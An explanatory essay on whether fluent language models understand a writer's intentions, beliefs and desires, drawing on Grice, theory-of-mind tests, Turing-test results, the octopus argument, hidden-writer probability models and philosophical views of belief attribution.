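# Do fluent language models understand what a writer intends, believes and wants? The arguments and the tests

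## Fluency, mental states, and the difference between competence and performance

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The best of these programs are fluent, meaning that they write grammatical, coherent prose in a style that suits the occasion. A person who reads a letter or a text message usually also works out what its writer intends, believes and wants. Psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models do this too, partly because they use the same words for different questions.

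The text message "Nice of you to turn up" can be thanks or a reproach. The sentence drops its opening "It was", as informal English allows, and literally says that the recipient came and that coming was kind. Its grammar and literal content don't determine which meaning the writer intends. It is thanks if it goes to a neighbour who sat through a long school concert. It is a reproach if it goes at twenty to nine to a colleague who was due at eight, and the writer then means nearly the opposite of the words. In that case, the writer believes that the colleague is late without a good excuse, intends the colleague to notice the annoyance, and wants an apology, punctuality tomorrow, or only to complain. Beliefs, intentions, desires and states of knowledge are mental states, as distinct from the words that express them.

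A language model could easily answer the reproach with a fluent reply such as "Sorry, the train was stuck outside Leeds". We would expect that reply from a system that had identified the writer's annoyance, but also from one whose training text contained many apologies after similar remarks.

### How the models come to write

The most common kind of language model learns by predicting the next word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model takes in a sequence of words and estimates what comes next. Training compares this estimate with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are often words and sometimes parts of words. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

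A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its replies. A reasoning model has had another round of training, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe the usual method, which is to train the model on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and then reward correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. These differences matter for any claim about minds because a finding about one kind of model may not hold for another.

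### Speaker meaning, and whose mind is in question

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of what it is to mean something by an utterance. In *Meaning* (1957), he began with a kind of meaning that involves no speaker. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but nobody meant anything by the spots. Three rings on a bus's bell, however, mean that the bus is full, and Grice pointed out that one can conclude from this that somebody, the conductor, meant that it was full, or at least should have.

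What a speaker means, on this account, depends on what the speaker intends. The University of Washington's *Grice on Meaning*, a teaching handout, sets out three intentions that the final version of the analysis requires. Applied to the late colleague, they run as follows:

1. The writer intends the colleague to believe that the writer is annoyed.
2. The writer intends the colleague to recognise that first intention.
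3. The writer intends the colleague to arrive at the belief by way of that recognition.

The third condition excludes what a text reveals about its writer's mind without the writer meaning it. Suppose that the message is full of typing errors because the writer was furious. The colleague may infer the fury from the errors, much as a doctor infers measles from spots, but the writer did not mean anything by them. Speaker meaning can also differ from what the sentence says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes one sign of this difference, that a speaker can cancel a suggestion without taking back the sentence. For example, the writer could add "No, really, thank you for coming" to cancel the reproach without retracting the original words.

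A reader needs some way of attributing intentions to recover speaker meaning. Psychologists call the general ability to attribute mental states to others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour, theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, said that a creature has a theory of mind if it ascribes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. The best-known tests of theory of mind are false-belief tasks, short stories in which a character is mistaken about the facts.

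A test may concern the mind of a character in a story, the story's author, or the user who writes the prompt. Suppose Ruth sends Tom the message about turning up in a novel, and a student pastes the page into a chatbot and asks whether the message is rude. Ruth is a character, so her beliefs are whatever the story makes them, and a careful story leaves little doubt about them. The novelist is the author and may intend readers to side with Ruth or to find her unbearable. The student is the user, who may want help with English irony, or may have received the same message from an employer that morning and want to know how worried to be. A model might track Ruth's beliefs without error and still misjudge the student, because the page contains no information about the student and the prompt contains very little.

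### Competence, performance and the route to an answer

Suppose the chatbot replies that Ruth is thanking Tom. It may lack the ability to recognise a reproach, or something about the occasion may have interfered. Cognitive scientists describe this as the difference between competence and performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has not forgotten how to conjugate the verb. Infants drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, so the fault may lie with their motor control. Other failures reflect a lack of competence. Researchers taught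 the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language, in case apes couldn't talk only because their vocal tracts were unsuitable, and he still did not acquire the syntax.

Millière and Rathkopf avoid saying that a program "knows" something, which may seem to beg the question. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour fits some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Their examples are a student who succeeds without competence by cheating on an exam and a student who knows the material but panics and fails. A model whose training text happened to include the test and its answers is like the student who cheats. A model can also be like the student who panics, because a test may require something besides the ability it is meant to measure (an auxiliary task demand). For example, *Agentic Large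 Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model that cannot reply in the format a false-belief test requires but may still assign the higher probability to the right completion.

A model may do well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure, or do badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models consider almost exclusively the first possibility. They see this as a bias, because researchers treat a model's poor score as proof that it lacks the competence, but would not do the same for a child or a chimpanzee.

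Another disagreement is about how a model reaches its answer. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, treat the attribution of mental states as a mapping from an observed action, A, to the mental state behind it, M. Behaviour-matching means that a model arrives at the same M as people do, while computation-matching means that it gets from A to M by the same kind of function. A stricter claim would be that this shared function is a full theory, a working model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, which the reader runs backwards from the action to its cause.

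A program that looks up every product in a stored table can give the same answers as people without having learned to multiply as they do. Hu and colleagues also imagine an engineer who has heard of the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and reaches for its own head. The engineer builds a robot with a single rule, which is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children. They argue that much of the conflict in the literature arises because most favourable findings rest on matching people's answers, while most unfavourable ones come from attempts to show that models compute their answers differently from people.

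Millière and Rathkopf think a model can be competent without using the same procedure as humans. A network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent at addition even if no human ever added that way, and they call it mechanistic chauvinism to deny this merely because the procedure is foreign. They agree that a lookup table would not count as competence. The two papers disagree only about methods that are general but not human, and the right standard for those depends on what one wants to find out. A psychologist who hopes to use a language model to study people needs it to compute as people do, but a general method is enough for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will cope with a request unlike any it has met before.

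### Two kinds of linguistic competence

The difference between replying fluently and grasping what the writer wants resembles one that Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) draw in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language. It includes knowing that the verb in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" agrees with "dogs" and not the nearer noun "bedroom", and knowing oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" is acceptable only because of the adjective. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding, such as recognising Ruth's reproach.

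They draw this line because language and reasoning can work separately in the adult human brain. The regions that process language respond when people listen, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or reason about other people's mental states. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and manage complicated social situations.

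Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models, too, can master the form of language without a matching ability to understand it in use. On a standard set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, against 89% for people. Models also handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but they had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax has improved, so has the semantics. That assessment dates from 2023 and 2024 and covers models up to GPT-4, so its scores are out of date. Its broad conclusion has held up longer. In October 2026 van Duijn and colleagues still described near-human mastery of form alongside an understanding in use that is real but uneven, though a good part of their evidence also comes from GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

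*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to the argument from the brain on the grounds that separate machinery in the adult does not show that language and thought develop separately in the individual, and that language may shape thinking in ways the studies of aphasia never tested. This is a fair point about people, but it matters less when the distinction is used to test machines, because that requires only that a system can get the form right and the use wrong. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats whether the mechanisms for form and use are separate inside a model as an empirical question, and suggests that if they are not, new architectures or training methods may be necessary to separate them.

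### Why fluency persuades

Good prose from a person is decent evidence of a mind, because until recently nothing else produced it. Mahowald and colleagues describe the resulting fallacy that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. *AI and its consequences for the written word* traces this fallacy to a line by the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér, that what is dimly said is dimly thought. Readers of chatbots infer the inverse, that what is clearly said is clearly thought, which does not follow from Tegnér's line.

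In 1950, Alan Turing based a test on the same link between language and thought. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and must decide which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report a controlled version, with the main experiments run in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analyzed 1,023 games. In each game, the interrogator chatted with the human and the machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. The language models were GPT-4.5 (2025), LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024) and GPT-4o (2024). The researchers also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Some of the models received a "persona" prompt telling them to write like an introverted young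 person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later round, 205 new participants played 396 fifteen-minute games, which used GPT-5 (2025) because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine witness | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | – |
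| GPT-5, persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the humans were. The result does not seem limited to English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges who played 36 games in Finnish were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, although the researchers had expected Finnish to make imitation harder.

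These figures don't measure understanding. They record only which witness the interrogator picked. Nobody checked whether the machine had correctly judged what the interrogator believed or wanted, and interrogators seldom tested anything of the kind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often gave linguistic style as the reason for their verdict. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being. They insist that superficial tricks cannot explain a win, since the machine must beat a real person each time. But if interrogators decide largely by style, a machine can beat a real person by having the more convincing style.

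The results without the persona do bear on theory of mind. The prompt still told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. To do so, they would have had to work out how an interrogator expects a human to sound, which means reasoning about someone else's beliefs. Their win rates fell to 36% and 38%. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes. In the persona condition, the researchers had worked that out for them. The evidence is modest because it rests on one minimal prompt, and among the online workers neither model fell significantly below chance.

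A judge's failure to tell machine from human may also reflect the judge's own limitations. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people and from two models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5, to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then saw the answers in pairs, one human and one machine, and said which was which. They did better than chance, but less well with GPT-5's answers than with GPT-4's. On a scale where zero is guessing, their sensitivity when asked to pick out the machine fell from 1.36 to 0.77. GPT-5 reached 2.09 as a judge on the same task, so the answers contained distinguishing information, most of which people missed. A simple statistical classifier could sort GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy using features such as punctuation and typing errors, which have no bearing on whether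 an answer got the character's motives right.

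## Whether predicting text can teach a system about the minds of its writers

A base model learns only from text, and its training documents carry no record of what their writers wanted apart from the words themselves. Some theorists conclude that meaning is missing from the training data and that no amount of training on text can supply it. Others reply that a text bears traces of its writer's beliefs and purposes, and that a model will predict the next word better if it picks up those traces.

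### Form, meaning and the octopus

The best-known argument for the first view comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding). Form, for them, is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Their argument has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to get from the form to the intent.
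2. Communicative intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, a bank account or a purely imaginary world.
3. The training data of a language model consist of form alone.
4. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn the relation.

It follows that a system that has only learned to predict strings has not learned meaning. Bender and Koller extend this conclusion to conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same wherever people use it. They hold that a listener starts from the conventional meaning, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to work out the speaker's intent, which is speaker meaning in Grice's sense. On this account, a model that has seen only form would lack both conventional meaning and speaker meaning.

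The first two premises define "meaning", and the third was true of the models of the time. The argument therefore depends on the fourth, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment related to John Searle's Chinese room. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

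The octopus can imitate B well enough while A chats about her day. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar words, so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for a way to defend herself. Bender and Koller say the octopus must fail here. When they gave GPT-2 (2019) the same plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

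Current models give sensible advice about bears. This does not refute the argument, which concerns systems trained only to predict strings. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data include information beyond form, and developers now train most chatbots on human ratings and often on images too. But the sensible advice does weaken the octopus story as support for the fourth premise, because the octopus overheard small talk between two people, whereas a language model has read advice for hikers and the rules of siege engineering. Bender and Koller answer that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This answer assumes that a system that doesn't grasp meaning must memorise replies, but a system that had learned how words combine could answer messages it had never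 seen.

Bender and Koller also describe two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and must then state what a program outputs, although it has never seen a program run. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller concede that the tests are unfair because the training data lack what the tests require, and say that this is their point.

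The Java case has a loophole, because programmers write tests into their code. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" pairs an expression with its value, and programmers mostly write assertions that hold. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked what a learner could recover from such clues if it could check, as often as it liked, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has one value wherever it occurs, these checks are enough to recover meaning. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first that equals the expression, and uses that string's position as a stand-in for the meaning. Two expressions then receive the same number exactly when they mean the same thing. If values can change with context, as those of variables and pronouns do,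 there are families of languages for which no finite number of checks is enough. This result concerns exact recovery in the worst case, so it doesn't establish how much of English a learner could recover approximately.

### What text can teach about concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the octopus story assumes that what a word refers to determines its meaning. Many words and phrases are meaningful without referring to anything one could pick out, such as "justice" or "aphid-sized accordion", which describes a thing that does not exist. Even "postage stamp" does not refer to one kind of object, since a country could make its stamps of glass or sell them purely online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. All of these share a role, because someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.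 On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word lies largely in its relations to other concepts. That would explain why people knew at once, when credit cards arrived, that they could buy stamps with them.

Text reflects many relations between concepts because people's concepts shaped it. Piantadosi and Hill compare the learner to someone who works out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's path, which is possible because gravity produced the path. They grant that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and that reference is part of the meaning of some words, but it would still know a good deal about coconuts. So if the octopus argument succeeds, it applies to the link between words and things in the world, not to the relations between concepts. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same choice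 using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense though both refer to Venus, and people used both for a long time without knowing that they referred to the same thing. If meaning is reference alone, a text-only model has none unless it gets reference by some indirect route, but it may have some meaning if sense counts too.

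Other replies try to show that a model's words can refer to things in the world. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one by Mandelkern and Linzen, who point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has used his name for generations. A model trained on that community's texts might inherit the reference in a similar way. Another reply is that if a model's representations of colour words have the same pattern of similarity as colours do in human vision, a handful of labelled examples might be enough to line up the two patterns. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that text statistics already contain some implicit grounding, citing similarities between the patterns that models extract from text, images, sound and brain recordings. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational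 content in Large Language Models?* (2025) identifies the assumption such a reply has to overturn, which is that a system cannot represent things in the world without the right causal or informational link to them.

Researchers still disagree. In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Bender and Koller defined meaning by communicative intent, but none of these replies explains how a learner could work out that intent from text. A reader may know exactly how "reproach" relates to "lateness" and "apology", and may even be able to point to the late colleague, without seeing that this message is a reproach. Piantadosi and Hill discuss intentions, but mainly whether a model's own output expresses any.

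### The writer as a hidden variable

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes how people produce text. Someone with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate, then puts it into words. A language model is trained only on the words, but they depend on the writer's beliefs, desires and intention, so inferring these would help the model predict the words. Suppose a text begins by claiming that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief is likely to think, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

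In the language of probability, the writer is a hidden variable. Let *w* range over the possible kinds of writer. Then

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_{w} P(\text{next word} \mid w, \text{text so far}) \times P(w \mid \text{text so far})$$

The first factor is the probability that a writer of kind *w* would use the word next. The second is the probability, given the text so far, that the writer is of that kind. The sum is an average of the first factor over all kinds of writer, weighted by the second. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) also write the probability of a whole text as an average, taken over the belief states its speaker might have. Their example is a line about swinging swords long ago, which is more likely to come from the Viking hero Ragnar than from someone reviewing a coffee maker.

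Take an invented review that begins "Brilliant umbrella." Out of 10,000 reviews with this opening, suppose that 9,000 are sincere and 1,000 sarcastic. Both kinds of reviewer are equally likely to go on with "I am", but after those words a sincere one writes "soaked" 1% of the time and a sarcastic one 30%. If "I am" comes straight after the opening, the probability of "soaked" is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039

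Now put a sentence in between: "It lasted to the end of the street." Suppose that 9 of the sincere reviewers write this, having perhaps bought a toy for a small child, and 36 of the sarcastic ones. Of the 45 reviews that contain the sentence, 36 are sarcastic, so the weight on sarcasm rises from 10% to 80%. If each kind of writer uses "soaked" as often as before, its probability becomes

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.242

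The new sentence raised the probability of "soaked" sixfold without mentioning rain or water, because it changed the estimate of who was writing. A model that ignored the clue would still put the probability at 3.9%, and training would penalise it more heavily for that. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Here it is 4.7 bits for the model that ignored the clue and 2.0 bits for the one that used it.

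The formula is an identity of probability theory and holds for any way of sorting writers, even by shoe size, so it does not prove that a model which predicts well must think about writers. A system could also reach 24.2% by counting how often "soaked" follows these exact words, but counting soon becomes impractical because long passages hardly ever recur. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate how much text a related task would require, that of recovering the logical relations between sentences from their raw frequencies. Four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly what GPT-3 (2020) trained on, and ten-word sentences some ten million times as much. A model therefore has to generalise from similar texts, and a good estimate of the writer's attitude is one compact way to do so. Sarcasm, unlike shoe size, affects the rest of the review, from the number of stars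 to the advice to other shoppers.

The same sum appears in work on how models learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model must infer a hidden concept behind a document to continue it coherently, and that it uses the same ability to guess what the examples have in common. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) replaces "writer" with "concept" in the formula and treats almost any helpful hidden information as a concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still builds on it. The hidden variable may be a topic, a format or a task, so success at this kind of inference is not by itself evidence that a model has inferred anything about a writer's mind.

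Andreas tentatively claims that actual language models, while predicting text, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, or of people mentioned in it. He also suggests that these representations influence what the model writes, as a person's intentions influence what the person says. His example is a version of GPT-3 from 2022. When a prompt said that Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected a bowling ball and a leaf to fall equally fast in a vacuum. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first. The same model could also fail to represent a consistent author. When a prompt said that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, the model added that her mother always used to make it for her. The sentences are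 grammatical, but a person with consistent beliefs would not write them together.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

To demonstrate the mechanism on a small scale, Andreas invented an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, on average a third from each type, and trained a small neural network of an older design (an LSTM) to predict them. The articles had no author labels.

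The network then wrote its own articles. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author, close to the mixture in the training data. Andreas also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article, and it identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. That is about the highest accuracy possible if the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap, and each statement counts as one token. Under those assumptions, one O-type article in sixteen will by chance open with five statements from a single set, so it will look the same at that point as the work of an A-type or B-type author. When Andreas started the network from its average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

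The experiment is historically interesting because it showed that prediction alone can lead a network to sort texts by author and use the result when it writes. The basis for sorting was very simple. An author in this world is only a list of statements, and the article is made up of those same statements, so inferring the author's beliefs only requires detecting which sentences occur together. The sarcastic reviewer is a harder case because the reviewer's words state the opposite of what the reviewer believes. Andreas acknowledges that real authors write to achieve goals and that their beliefs are too complicated for such lists. He also says that the evidence from larger models, most of it from measurements of their internal activity, covers narrow aspects of belief and intention, not a general ability.

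### A limit on what words alone convey

Even an ideal inference about the writer can use only what the text contains. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*. Their model of communication has three main parts: the speaker's intended meaning *M*, the utterance *U*, and the context *C*. Context covers everything except the current utterance, including who is speaking and what the two people have already said. It influences what the speaker wants to convey and which words they choose. The speaker and listener share this context. The speaker produces a single utterance, and the listener cannot ask questions.

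They measure uncertainty by entropy, written *H*, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of an even choice between two possibilities. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after someone has read the utterance alone splits into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who knew the context. The second is the uncertainty that knowing the context would remove. Suppose that "Nice of you to turn up" is thanks half the time and a reproach half the time, and that anyone who knows the occasion can tell which. The words alone leave one bit of uncertainty, all of it in the second part. Cheng and Cotterell assume that language is generally like this and that people who share a context mostly understand each other.

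Their first theorem puts a ceiling on *p*, the probability of recovering exactly the right meaning from the utterance alone, when there is a finite number |*M*| of possible meanings:

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|M| - 1)}$$

Here *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The result follows from Fano's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, and from the fact that processing a message cannot add information to it. It therefore applies to any system that reads the utterance, regardless of its size or how much text it has trained on. The limit can be higher than any system could reach. With five possible meanings and utterances that always leave an even choice between two of them, the formula allows up to 83% success, but the best achievable rate is 50%.

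A second theorem extends the ceiling to continuous meanings such as shades of colour, where a guess counts as right if it falls within a set distance of the truth. Its proof is less secure because Cheng and Cotterell divide the range of meanings into bins, then assume that a guess within that distance always lands in the same bin as the true meaning. This assumption fails near the border between two bins, where a guess can be very close to the true meaning but land in the neighbouring bin. The theorem for exact recovery does not depend on this assumption.

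They tested the first theorem on Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, as in asking a dinner companion "Have chewing gum?" The task was to identify the intended pronoun from twelve options in 904,996 short lines, 20.3% of which had dropped it. According to the theorem, accuracy could not exceed about 93%. A crude rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%. Classifiers that read the internal activity of six models stayed below the theorem's limit and did not do much better than the rule. Three models had trained on text alone (Qwen-2.5 14B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, all 2024) and three on images as well (LLaVA 1.5 7B, 2023; Qwen-2.5 VL 7B and Gemma 3 12B, both 2025).

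Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on forms learn "provably impoverished representations of intended meaning". Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that there is a limit to what any person or model can infer from an utterance without its context. A native speaker of Mandarin who received those subtitles one at a time, in random order, would face the same limit. Language models usually have more context than that. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot ordinarily has it in the prompt, along with whatever the user has explained about the situation. The experiment withheld the preceding lines of dialogue, which would often have settled who "you" was. Cheng and Cotterell leave limits under richer contexts to further work, and they accept that text-only models can do well when the words themselves carry a lot of information about the intended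 meaning.

### What argument can settle without experiments

If people with different intentions tend to write different things, then text carries information about intentions. This follows from probability theory alone, and it rules out the strongest reading of the octopus argument, that form contains no information about intent. Bender and Koller come close to granting this when they say that whatever the octopus learned reflects the communicative intents of A and B. The theorem on exact recovery does not depend on experiments either. When the same words serve two purposes and nothing else in the prompt distinguishes them, a better model still cannot determine which purpose the writer has, so it may be sensible to answer "Is my boss annoyed with me?" by asking what happened that morning.

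Most cases fall between these two, and the answer then depends on how people write and what training produces. Theory can mislead about both. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2022 that, given certain assumptions about writers, an ideal language model would encode which sentences entail which. In the simplest version, a speaker picks at random among the sentences he believes. After "I have two cats", he is exactly as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat himself, because the second sentence is true whenever the first is. More realistic speakers want to be informative and brief, so they rarely state what they have already implied, and for them the proof yields a test based on redundancy.

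Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama-2 (2023). On general collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, but in the wrong direction. The models rated entailed sentences as more likely to follow, while the theory predicted they would be less likely. The theory was wrong to assume that writers avoid redundancy. In books, news stories, reviews and other web text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them, while speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most a few in 100,000. People repeat themselves, often to explain something, and the models had picked up this habit.

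## Philosophical arguments over what counts as understanding another mind

Suppose a model has learned everything text can convey about its writers and always answers the message about turning up as a perceptive person would. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it understands the writer. Some would judge by its answers alone, while others would also want evidence about how it produced them or what kind of thing it is.

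### Judging by behaviour

Dispositionalists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), dispositionalists would have to check whether a program's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold the related view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be interpreted as rational given those beliefs and desires.

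Dennett called his method the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, credits it with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given those. In his summary, which PsychTable's *Intentional Stance* reproduces, anything that can be predicted and explained this way is an intentional system "whatever its innards". He thought the observer was picking out real patterns in human affairs, not making the beliefs up. A passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* describes these patterns as persisting through physical disturbances that might as well be random.

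People also talk this way about things that nobody thinks have beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed. This shorthand is harmless because nobody expects the watch to learn from the mistake. The stance explains more in a case from *AI Wellbeing*, where a program built on a language model holds many conversations in a day and a party gradually takes shape. Little connects the conversations unless we attribute to the program the goal of holding a party.

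On this view, a model must have beliefs about someone else's beliefs and wishes to understand their mind. It has such beliefs if the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it does, for example that it believes the writer is annoyed. A single apology is weak evidence of that belief. The evidence would be stronger if the model also dropped the apology when told about the school concert, and advised the late colleague against replying with a joke. If it apologised and then drafted a follow-up in which the writer was delighted, that would be evidence against the belief.

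*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that beliefs can be harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model takes the writer to be annoyed in one role and grateful in another, an interpretationist may find no single set of beliefs that fits both.

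### Right answers from the wrong cause

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would give sensible answers to anything and still have no intelligence. Its programmers make an enormous but finite list of every conversation that can be typed within an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each later remark, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

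Block said that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. Under this doctrine, a being can be intelligent without thinking as humans do. If we traded with Martians, read their journals and then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only machines whose replies were all thought of in advance.

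*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposed that 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour's test would take about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to a definition of intelligence, but it does not show that any actual program works like his machine.

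The size of the table does matter for actual programs. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that the resources such a table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, holds about 10¹³ bits, so it cannot contain a prepared reply to every conversation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the analogy of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer to 13 × 12. If a model still responds well to messages unlike any in its training text, it must be doing more than looking up whole conversations.

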